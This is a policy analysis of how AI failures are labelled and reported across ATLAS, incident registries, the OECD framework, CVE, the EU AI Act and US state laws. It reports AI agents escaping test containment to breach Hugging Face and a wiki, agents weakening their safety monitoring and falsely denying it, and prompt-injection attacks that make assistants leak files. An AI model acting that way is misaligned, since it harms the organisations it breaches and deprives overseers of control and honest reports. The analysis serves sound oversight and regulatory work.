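ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. It groups techniques, such as poisoning a model's training data, under "tactics", which are the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack. It also contains defences and case studies. An analyst could break the salary leak into three steps (planting the hidden text, redirecting the assistant and getting the file out), then look for a technique that matches each one.

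MITRE used this method in February 2026, when a team mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS. According to MITRE (2026), the team identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. If many attacks depend on one step, defenders can concentrate on blocking it.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly, though published totals can exaggerate the growth. ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies in version 5.0. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for November 2025. The training company EC-Council reports 170 techniques and 57 case studies, but the 170 probably includes sub-techniques. If so, the combined total of techniques and sub-techniques rose from 140 to 170. According to MITRE (2026), more than 45 of these came from a MITRE project that extended coverage of agents and language models.

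Each technique in ATLAS now has a "maturity" grade based on the evidence that it works. "Feasible", for example, means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades help defenders avoid treating a laboratory result as a common attack. But ATLAS describes what adversaries do, so it has no natural category for failures without one, such as an assistant refunding too much money because a customer sounded upset.

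### Records of events

The Agent Incident Registry covers failures of AI agents both with and without an attacker. Kumar, HN and colleagues built it to compare publicly reported failures with the tests that researchers run on agents (*The Agent Incident Registry*, 2026). They collected 602 candidate cases from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records.

Each record has a permanent identifier, such as AIR-2025-0039, that the registry never reassigns. The labels are separate, so a curator can change them without changing the identifier. If investigators later discovered that an employee, not the assistant, sent the salary file, the curator could correct the label for who acted, and existing citations would still work. By contrast, AVID's identifiers contain an R for a report or a V for a vulnerability, which makes part of the classification permanent.

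The registry also separates three facts that the word "incident" often combines: who acted, how the case became public and whether anyone suffered harm. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry labels this case "demonstrated" because no source documented harm to a customer. It records actual harm in another case, in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database.

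This distinction changes what the totals appear to show:

| How the case became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Among the 336 cases in which a generative AI system acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. Many of the cases without actual harm came from a few prolific security researchers. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share involving actual harm rose to 40%. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to cause harm, because nobody counted the agents that worked properly.

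The same caution applies to comparisons between kinds of agent. Among the 336 cases, actual harm appears in 54% of the 59 involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of the 83 involving simple assistants. But 76 of the assistant cases came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, compared with only 26 of the fully autonomous ones. The gap may therefore reflect what researchers chose to study.

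The registry's best-supported result is that InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents, covers only 3 of the registry's 12 types of system. Every test also involves an attacker's instruction, so InjecAgent leaves out the kind of failure in the registry's 92 cases with no attacker. This result doesn't require a representative sample, because one real case can show that a test set has missed something. The result doesn't show how often such failures occur, and matching test cases to types of system is partly a matter of judgement.

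The labels have weaker support than the number of records suggests. One curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked all 487 records with those labels visible, which ruled out measuring independent agreement. In 113 records, who acted is marked as debatable. The sources did not show whether a safeguard had worked in 390 cases, and the field for an agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. The authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they label it. They plan a correction process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data in September 2026.

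The OECD's framework is meant to help governments compare incidents across countries. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four sources, including the AIID and an international portal for product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill important gaps.

Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, country, developer, and system name and version are optional, which makes reporting easier for a member of the public who doesn't know which model a company uses. However, two people could submit valid reports of the salary leak without enough detail for an official to tell that both describe the same event. Authorities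 that adopt the framework can make more fields mandatory.

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit incidents to AIM, but in September 2025 AIM still relied only on news. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, such as the Netherlands, use the framework to share information internally.

### The salary leak under three schemas

The table shows how the opening case could be recorded under FLARE-AI, the Agent Incident Registry and the OECD framework if the stranger received the file and the firm later made the leak public.

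| Detail | FLARE-AI | Agent Incident Registry | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Security incident | In the wild, with actual harm | "Incident" |
| Assistant's part | Written description | "Agent acted" | "Direct cause" or "contributing factor" |
| Route of attack | Attacker's aim and resources; steps to reproduce | Enterprise assistant; indirect prompt injection | Written description |
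| Human control | No separate field in the published example | "Assistant" or "semi-autonomous" | "High-action autonomy" |
| Harm | Loss of privacy; groups affected | Real party affected | Economic harm or harm to rights; number affected |
| Product | Required | Vendor and type of system | Optional |
| Country | Optional | Not recorded | Optional |

The FLARE-AI report would be the most useful to the assistant's developer, who could follow its steps to reproduce the leak. It could also reach several organisations at once. But if the firm and an outside researcher each filed a report, the reports would have different identifiers, and recipients would have to work out that both described the same leak.

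The Agent Incident Registry would merge those accounts, and its labels would let a researcher find other cases in which an email redirected an assistant. It would not record the country, so a regulator could not use it to count leaks in one jurisdiction. It also depends on published evidence, so there would probably be no record if the firm had kept quiet.

An OECD report could record the industry, the number of employees affected and the firm's response. The cause of the leak, a malicious email, would appear only in the description, where one person might call it "prompt injection" and another "phishing". An official could count the harm accurately without being able to tell which defence would have prevented it.

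The labels for human control are uncertain. Under the registry's rules, "assistant" fits because the employee had asked for a summary and the system had no continuing task of its own. "Semi-autonomous" also has some support, since the system sent a file without approval. The OECD's label "high-action autonomy" fits because no human was involved in the decision to send the file. Someone comparing the two databases might wrongly conclude that their entries describe different kinds of product.

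Now suppose a researcher had sent the email to a test account containing a fake file. The case would be a vulnerability in FLARE-AI, a demonstration in the registry and a hazard in the OECD framework. All three categories indicate that nobody has been harmed yet, but software would need a table of equivalent terms to recognise this.

### Adding AI fields to CVE

Some companies would prefer to extend the CVE Program. The security company Palo Alto Networks argues in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) that backdoored models and poisoned datasets fall outside the programme's traditional scope, which leaves security teams with blind spots. It supports building on existing systems because organisations already use them. It also supports a US government plan for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI.

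The gap is narrower than Palo Alto Networks suggests, because the CVE rules already allow an identifier for a legitimate model that an attacker has replaced with a malicious one. A poisoned image dataset is a better example of this gap, since it may have no software defect, yet anyone who trains a model on it needs to know its name and version. The company does not propose specific fields, but a useful record might identify the dataset, the models trained on it and the trigger that activates the planted behaviour.

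Adding such fields need not disrupt existing software. The vulnerability-numbering project GCVE already supports optional information attached to a whole record or a single field. GCVE's *BCP-05-X-01* (2026) uses this to show where AI helped write or classify a record. The extension can also name the model and state whether a person reviewed the result. *GCVE* (2026) presents it as a way to extend records without breaking the tools that read them. It covers only AI used in making records, but a similar extension could cover flaws in AI products.

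FLARE-AI takes a third approach and converts its reports into CVE-compatible fields. Details such as the type of flaw, the privileges an attacker needs and the effect on confidentiality transfer easily. Information about the people harmed may not, because vulnerability records don't require it. For the salary leak, the converted report could include the method of attack on the assistant but omit the employees whose pay became known.

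The CVE Program has concentrated on guidance. Besides the draft playbook on when AI flaws should get identifiers, its Board discussed publishing case studies of different kinds of CVE, an idea that had broad support according to the minutes. Case studies could help different vendors treat similar prompt injections the same way without changing the record format.

Larger changes would face practical obstacles. At the programme's July 2026 forum, participants identified gaps in product names, identifiers and other data, but reached no clear consensus on the scope of wider reform. Some wanted stability because they had few resources to spare, according to the CVE Program. The workload is also rising. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Each new mandatory field would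 add work to every record, including the great majority unrelated to AI.

### A separate registry or a larger CVE?

The main argument for extending CVE is that people already act on its records. A hospital's security team may have software that checks the hospital's products against new CVE records every day, so the team would learn of an AI flaw there without finding another database. AVID's history supports this argument, because some of the reports that revived it began as CVE records.

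A separate registry can accept misbehaviour that involves no attacker, such as the office assistant sending the salary file to the wrong colleague because it misunderstood a request. The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 such failures. If the CVE Program admitted all of them, security teams would have to search through more records of flaws they cannot patch. NVIDIA already objects to giving models CVEs when the fix belongs in the surrounding software, and that objection would be stronger for a misunderstood request.

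Another registry could worsen fragmentation. Reporters already face too many forms, so Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to connect existing databases rather than compete with them. They also warn that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place would create a target for attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by storing no reports centrally, although each recipient still has to protect its own copy.

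The choice also affects who assigns the labels. Under an extended CVE, AI vendors would often classify flaws in their own products. An outside registry could provide a second opinion, but it would have less access to technical evidence and might have commercial interests of its own. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* identifies seven design choices for a reporting system, including who reports, whether reporting is enforced, whether reporters can be anonymous and what happens after a report is made. Adopting a new set of fields settles few of these choices, whichever organisation does it.

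The strongest case is for separate records that cite each other's identifiers. The office assistant's flaw could have a CVE record naming the affected versions, and an incident registry could describe the leak and the people it harmed. AVID and the Agent Incident Registry can already link to CVE records, so little would need to be built. An assistant's misunderstanding could be recorded only as an incident.

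CVE would still benefit from one optional field stating whether a flaw is in a model, its training data or the surrounding software. Maugeri had to use AI agents to find the CVE records that concerned AI, and this field would make that search much easier. Vendors might leave it blank or choose the answer that suits them, so researchers would need to check a sample against the descriptions.

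## How legal definitions turn a label into a duty

The schemas described above are voluntary, but several laws define their own categories of AI or security failure. A company whose case fits one of these categories must report it to an authority by a deadline.

The label can affect how quickly a company has to act. OpenAI called its agents' takeover of a German wiki a case of misalignment. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company has signed an EU code of practice that gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Misalignment that causes no demonstrable harm has no obvious deadline.

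### Who must report, and when

The table lists the main duties in the EU, California and New York. A "provider" is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market.

| Legal trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Serious incident", EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start later |
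| "Serious incident", EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
| "Actively exploited vulnerability", EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Warning in 24 hours; details in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available | 11 September 2026 |
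| "Severe incident", EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Same | Warning in 24 hours; details in 72 hours; final report a month later | 11 September 2026 |
| "Critical safety incident", California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| "Critical safety incident", New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

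### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, which Sidhu and colleagues quote:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
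- serious harm to property or the environment.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident. If an AI system managing a power grid cut off a town's electricity for an hour, the OECD could count the blackout as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure. Under the AI Act, the disruption would also have to be irreversible, so the blackout probably would not qualify unless it caused another listed harm, such as the death of a hospital patient.

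The official text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or probably did. The provider must report within 15 days of the day when it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. A provider that is still investigating can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule could preserve evidence that incident databases often lack.

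The start date of the duty to report is not entirely clear. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed parts of the Act and attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The amended timetable in *Article 113* delays the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It does not delay the duty to report in Article 73, which is in a different chapter. That duty has therefore formally begun, but a provider could reasonably argue that no system is legally "high-risk" yet and that it has nothing to report.

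The European Commission was meant to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025 but published a draft that September (European Commission, 2025). The draft excludes the separate duty on general-purpose models.

That duty applies to models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement for providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". The duty has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Office can now seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for providing incomplete information.

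The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives a company less reason to choose a milder label for an incident, though act legal thinks it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Exploited flaws and severe incidents

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, whether or not they contain AI. The European Commission (2026) says the Act will apply by the end of 2027, but under the text adopted in 2024, the reporting duties in Article 14 start earlier, on 11 September 2026. The AI omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this date, because it amends only the AI Act and two other regulations, on aviation and machinery.

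A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The shop assistant's flaw, which is that it changes email addresses without checking who is asking, would meet this definition after the first theft. The software company would then have 24 hours from learning of the theft to send a warning, even if the flaw had no CVE identifier. Before the first theft, the company would have no duty to report the flaw, even if the attack was easy.

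An incident affecting a product's security is "severe" if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. The incident must have happened, but it can qualify before it causes any damage. For example, if an intruder got into the server where a company prepares software updates and might be able to add malicious code to the next one, the company would have to report the incident even if the intruder had changed nothing.

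### "Critical safety incident" in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It has four categories of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical settings that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
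3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be reportable under the first category only if it led to injury or death.

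New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, which Illinois has also adopted. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the New York act would have tied reporting to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the final law's start date and 72-hour deadline.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) criticise this approach as circular. A government may need a developer's report to find out whether a model was deceptive or dangerous, but the developer has to report only if those facts are already established. They would base the duty on whether information is likely to change how the public or government understands the risks. Developers could then have to report unexpected hacking ability or a failed safeguard.

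Their proposal would capture more events before harm occurs. But the developer would still judge what was "unexpected", so it would keep some control over what it reports. More reports would also take more work to prepare and read. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, and that regulators should have the power to adjust the rules and demand further details. Existing state laws require little more than the date of an event and a brief summary.

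### Four events under each definition

The next table applies the definitions to four kinds of event. The answers are interpretations, since no court has ruled on these cases. They ignore start dates so that the definitions can be compared.

| Definition | Must harm have happened? | Claude Code marker | Unexploited prompt-injection flaw | Agent enters an outside system during a test | Agent deceives its developer |
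|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | No | No | Probably not | No, without a listed harm |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Unlikely | No | Disputed | No, without a listed harm |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | No, but someone must have exploited the flaw | No | No | Possibly, for the maker of the breached product | No |
| Severe incident | No, if the incident could cause it | Unlikely | No | Possibly, for the maker of the breached product | Unlikely |
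| Critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | No | No | Probably not | Possibly |

The hidden marker in Claude Code comes closest to the AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental-rights law, which does not require the breach to be "serious". An engineer in Berlin whose laptop was set to Shanghai time might argue that Anthropic had unlawfully processed personal data. But ordinary program code did the checking, and a programming tool is not normally a high-risk AI system. A complaint under data-protection law would be more direct. The marker does not fit the definition of an exploited vulnerability because it gave attackers no way in.

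When Mozilla's researchers showed that hidden instructions could make Claude Code run an attacker's commands, AIM labelled the case an incident. None of the laws would have required a report, because the attack was a demonstration with no reported victims. If a criminal later used the same flaw, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the manufacturer to send a warning within a day of learning about it. The AI Act would require a report only if the attack led to one of the four harms it lists.

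For the intrusion, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the maker of the breached product to report the exploited flaw, so OpenAI would not have to report a flaw in somebody else's software that its agents had used. It is also unclear whether an AI agent with no human attacker behind it counts as a "malicious actor".

HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concludes that UK and EU rules on reporting personal data breaches apply in the same way when there is no human attacker. An organisation that an agent breaks into may therefore have to report a loss of personal data even if nobody intended the attack.

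Arnold and Llerena applied the state laws' definition to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. The first three categories did not fit because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth was doubtful because the models might have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, or they might have used every available means to solve the task without trying to hide it. The test measured hacking ability and was not designed to elicit deception, which favours reporting. The hardest requirement to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk.

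The intrusions by Anthropic's models fit the fourth category less well, because the company found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 allegedly deceived outside software developers, but the law covers deception of the model's own developer.

The best candidate for a reportable deception is the October case in which two OpenAI agents weakened their safety monitoring and one then falsely denied it. The agents were following routine instructions, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not apply. Whether OpenAI had to report the case would depend on whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI's suggested explanation, "benign" over-persistence, is right, the case probably falls outside the definition. A developer's own explanation of an incident can therefore affect whether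 it reports the incident.

Under the AI Act, the same deception would not be a serious incident without a listed harm. The Act's definition covers both incidents and malfunctions, so it applies whether an intrusion resulted from a badly configured test or a misaligned model. Anthropic changed its explanation between July and September, which could affect how it corrects the problem but would not by itself change whether the event was a "serious incident".

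### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission began using its powers soon after it got them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, but said some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

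That month, the Commission also confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki. The takeover had happened in the spring, and OpenAI had confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". He also did not say which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. A company can file a report as a precaution, so the filing does not show that OpenAI or the Commission considers the case a serious incident.

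On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel of independent experts about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether companies ran models in environments the models could not escape.

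Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The requests concerned OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission had asked for more detail on the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of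 6 December, it had not announced a finding against either company.

### Does the research exemption apply?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before a company puts them on the market or into service. The question is whether the exemption still applies when a model under test breaks into somebody else's computers.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the law exempts tests before release. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes his view that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, and that the law "never envisaged" such escapes. Küsters agrees about the exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, and connects a model's access to the market with the duty to report serious incidents.

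An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording favours Scannell when no customer has ever been able to use the model. The exemption depends on whether the company has released the model, even if a test's effects spread. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

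The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data. The Commission could invoke this exclusion because the agents reached real systems, but an accidental escape fits the definition poorly. A test in which somebody deliberately gives an agent internet access might fit better.

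Scannell's argument is weaker for models already on the market. Arnold and Llerena write that the Hugging Face breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, and Anthropic has released some of the models in its own cases. An investigator would need to know when each test ran and when each model went on sale in the EU, because the label "test incident" settles the question only if the test came before the release.

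The Commission may also be able to avoid this argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might then treat the intrusions as evidence that a company had assessed its risks badly, including the risks of models it already sells. It would not have to show that the test itself broke the Act, but it would still have to connect the failure to a duty that applied at the time.

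Internal models are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards, so a broad exemption for them could leave some of the most dangerous events outside the law. A narrow exemption, however, could discourage companies from testing for dangerous abilities or disclosing what went wrong. The Commission tries to avoid this by interpreting the law to exempt contained tests, but a company cannot know in advance that its test will stay contained.

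### Do database labels have legal force?

None of the reporting duties above depends on a label in a public database. A company has to apply the legal definition to the facts, and a regulator can disagree with both the company's conclusion and the database's label.

In the OECD's AIM entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), AIM's software labelled the breach an incident because the attack had compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. But even if a regulator accepted that this was critical infrastructure, the AI Act would require the disruption to be serious and irreversible. AIM's entries are also not official OECD views.

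Labels can still influence regulators. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the Commission seeks to align the AI Act's incident monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". This could make the two sets of records easier to compare, but the Act's stricter tests would still apply. Several deadlines run from when a company learns of an event, and a database entry might help to show that date. If a company's security team had replied to a public report in March, the company would find it hard to claim that it first heard of the problem in June.

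A CVE identifier can have a more direct effect. In 2021, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which ordered federal civilian agencies to repair the flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. A flaw can enter that catalogue only if it has a CVE identifier and CISA has both evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to recommend. If a CNA refuses an identifier for a prompt-injection flaw, CISA cannot use the catalogue to order agencies to fix it, even if attackers are already exploiting it.

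Government databases do not always issue orders, either. The NVDB's notice about Claude Code, for example, only gave advice.

Authorities and private parties can also act on an event that fits none of the reporting definitions. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit in which a non-profit alleges that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer-crime law, a claim OpenAI calls completely without merit. It also notes that on 14 October the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on safety incidents.

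## How labels spread, persist and get corrected

A label can affect what people do even when it triggers no legal duty. If software and office routines keep the first label in use, engineers and regulators may continue to act on it after someone has shown that it is wrong.

*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, contains the best-known theory of how labels persist. They argue that people build classifications into forms, software and routine work, and then stop noticing them. Changing a category later means changing everything that relies on it. One of their examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death. According to Bowker and Star, an early version had about 200 categories because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time. Another example is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned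 each person a race. People could apply to be reclassified, but their first classification had often already determined where they could live.

These classifications had governments behind them and lasted for decades. Labels on AI failures are much newer, and could constrain later responses in four ways:

- Software copies a record into scanners, advisories and other databases.
- Organisations assign staff and money according to the category.
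- People or software fit later cases to the first one.
- A change of categories makes old and new figures hard to compare.

### Software copies the record

Copying is the best documented of the four because of a case involving fabricated software flaws. In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 vulnerability reports, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database library. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), an analysis for the security company JFrog, found that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug but had unverified details.

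Coopersmith (2026) writes in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that only some of the 55 had appeared on the CVE List. Those that did also reached the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Berger examined six of the SQLite records in the NVD, three with critical scores and three with high scores.

Berger compiled the SQLite versions named in the six reports and ran the reports' sample attacks, none of which worked. One report placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers did not add until 2025, long after the version it named. Another cited line 3,555 of a file with only 2,706 lines. This is strong evidence that all six flaws were invented, though Berger gives less detail about the other four. An AI-text detector also suggested that a language model wrote the reports, but this is less certain because such detectors make mistakes.

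The record with the highest score, CVE-2026-51302, spread quickly:

1. On 27 July at 15:41 UTC, software at the Dutch cybersecurity agency created its own copy, NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026).
2. Twenty minutes later, an automated import added the description to Red Hat's bug tracker, as Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026) shows.
3. Red Hat gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0.
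4. By the evening of 29 July, the Dutch agency's software had revised its copy 19 times. The copy listed 22 products and components as affected, all but one of them Red Hat's, with a score of 10.0.
5. On 30 July, Berger noticed that Red Hat had lowered its score to 7.6.
6. On 31 July, MITRE, which had assigned the identifiers, rejected the batch.

Red Hat's lower score was still for a flaw that did not exist. A revised score can therefore make it look as if somebody has verified a report when they have only reconsidered how bad the flaw would be.

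MITRE's rejection also took longer to appear in some organisations' data than in others'. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304* (2026), which gathers their data on another of the fakes, shows that the NVD marked it as rejected within an hour. The Linux company SUSE still rated it "important" in a file issued more than nine hours after the rejection. On 4 August, Red Hat's data listed 106 products as unaffected but one as affected.

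Some pages keep the original claim. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* says that a third fake is fictitious and does not affect the company's products, but the description above that statement still begins "A flaw was found in SQLite." Invicti, which sells security scanners, lists CVE-2026-51302 as critical in *Sqlite Use After Free Vulnerability* and does not mention the rejection. The page is undated and may predate the rejection.

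These records described flaws that did not exist, yet engineers at several companies spent time disproving them. It is less clear whether anyone changed a product because of them. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* warns that an AI coding agent might alter working code to repair an invented flaw, but gives no example.

### Staff and money follow the category

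Few organisations can repair every flaw at once, so many set deadlines by severity or type. The effect of these labels is clearest where rules require the deadlines, as CISA's do for US federal agencies.

Most of the other evidence is testimony. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a project whose data-transfer library has roughly thirty billion installations. In *a CVE dispute*, he writes that every CVE the project publishes creates work for security teams around the world. The project therefore does not assign identifiers to bugs that it thinks almost nobody could exploit. His account is plausible, but he does not estimate how much time or money those teams spend on each CVE.

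The label may also change what software maintainers do. SecurityBrief UK reports that many maintainers who doubt a CVE fix the reported bug anyway, because this takes less effort than disputing the record. Volunteers could then spend time on harmless bugs while more serious work waits. The report gives no figure for how often this happens.

The effect of a label is hard to separate from the effect of the failure it describes. A serious flaw tends to receive both a high score and a quick response, and engineers might have responded just as quickly without the score.

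Alibaba announced its ban on Claude Code before China's industry ministry published the "backdoor" warning, so the warning did not cause the ban.

### Later cases follow earlier ones

An analyst who is unsure how to label a flaw may look up a similar one and copy its category. Software trained on past labels can do the same on a larger scale.

Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* that tools trained on the NVD's weakness types risk learning its labelling patterns, including its mistakes. They therefore built their own labelling tool from MITRE's weakness definitions instead of past labels.

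Some experimental evidence supports this concern. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, trained models to predict severity from one organisation's scores and tested them on another's. Accuracy fell by as much as 40%. The models had apparently learned how a particular organisation scores flaws as well as how severe the flaws were.

The evidence that people follow precedent is weaker. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) sometimes gives different scores to flaws with identical descriptions. In one Microsoft example, one such flaw was rated medium and another critical. That is hard to explain if earlier cases strongly constrain later ones, although the scorers may have known details that the descriptions omitted. The comparable leaks in Claude Code and GitLab, both AI flaws, also received different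 weakness types.

A missing label can also mislead readers. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that when the NVD has analysed a record without adding its own score, readers may assume that it agrees with the CNA. This could become more common now that NIST no longer routinely gives a second score. Readers might then believe that two organisations share a rating that a vendor gave its own product.

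### New categories break comparisons

When categories change, the number of failures recorded in each one can rise or fall even if the failures themselves stay the same. CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, was added in November 2024. A researcher who counted CVE records under that number would find none from before then, although attackers were already using the technique.

*Cleaning the NVD* (2020) documents inconsistencies in severity ratings and attributes them to the adoption of version 3 of the scoring system, which did not exist when analysts scored older flaws. A researcher comparing flaws from before and after the change has to convert the old scores or leave them out.

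The CVE Program's rules make some inconsistencies between older and newer records unavoidable. If people come to agree on how to treat an issue that resembles a vulnerability, the program must consider updating its rules, but it must not apply any change to existing records. If it decided next year that extracting memorised training data always counts as a vulnerability, the number of such records would probably rise, and someone unaware of the new rule could conclude that models had become less secure.

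Changing a database's categories makes older and newer cases harder to compare, and how much harder depends on the change. Keeping the old categories would preserve comparisons but make new failures harder to describe. Researchers can avoid some of this trade-off by labelling a sample of cases under both the old and new categories and measuring the difference.

### How often labels are wrong

Nong and colleagues examined 15,556 flaws in open-source software to measure errors in the NVD's weakness types. Each flaw had a published code fix, so they could compare the NVD's type with the actual mistake. Their tool uses one AI component to choose a type from the evidence and another to decide whether the NVD's type, if different, is also reasonable.

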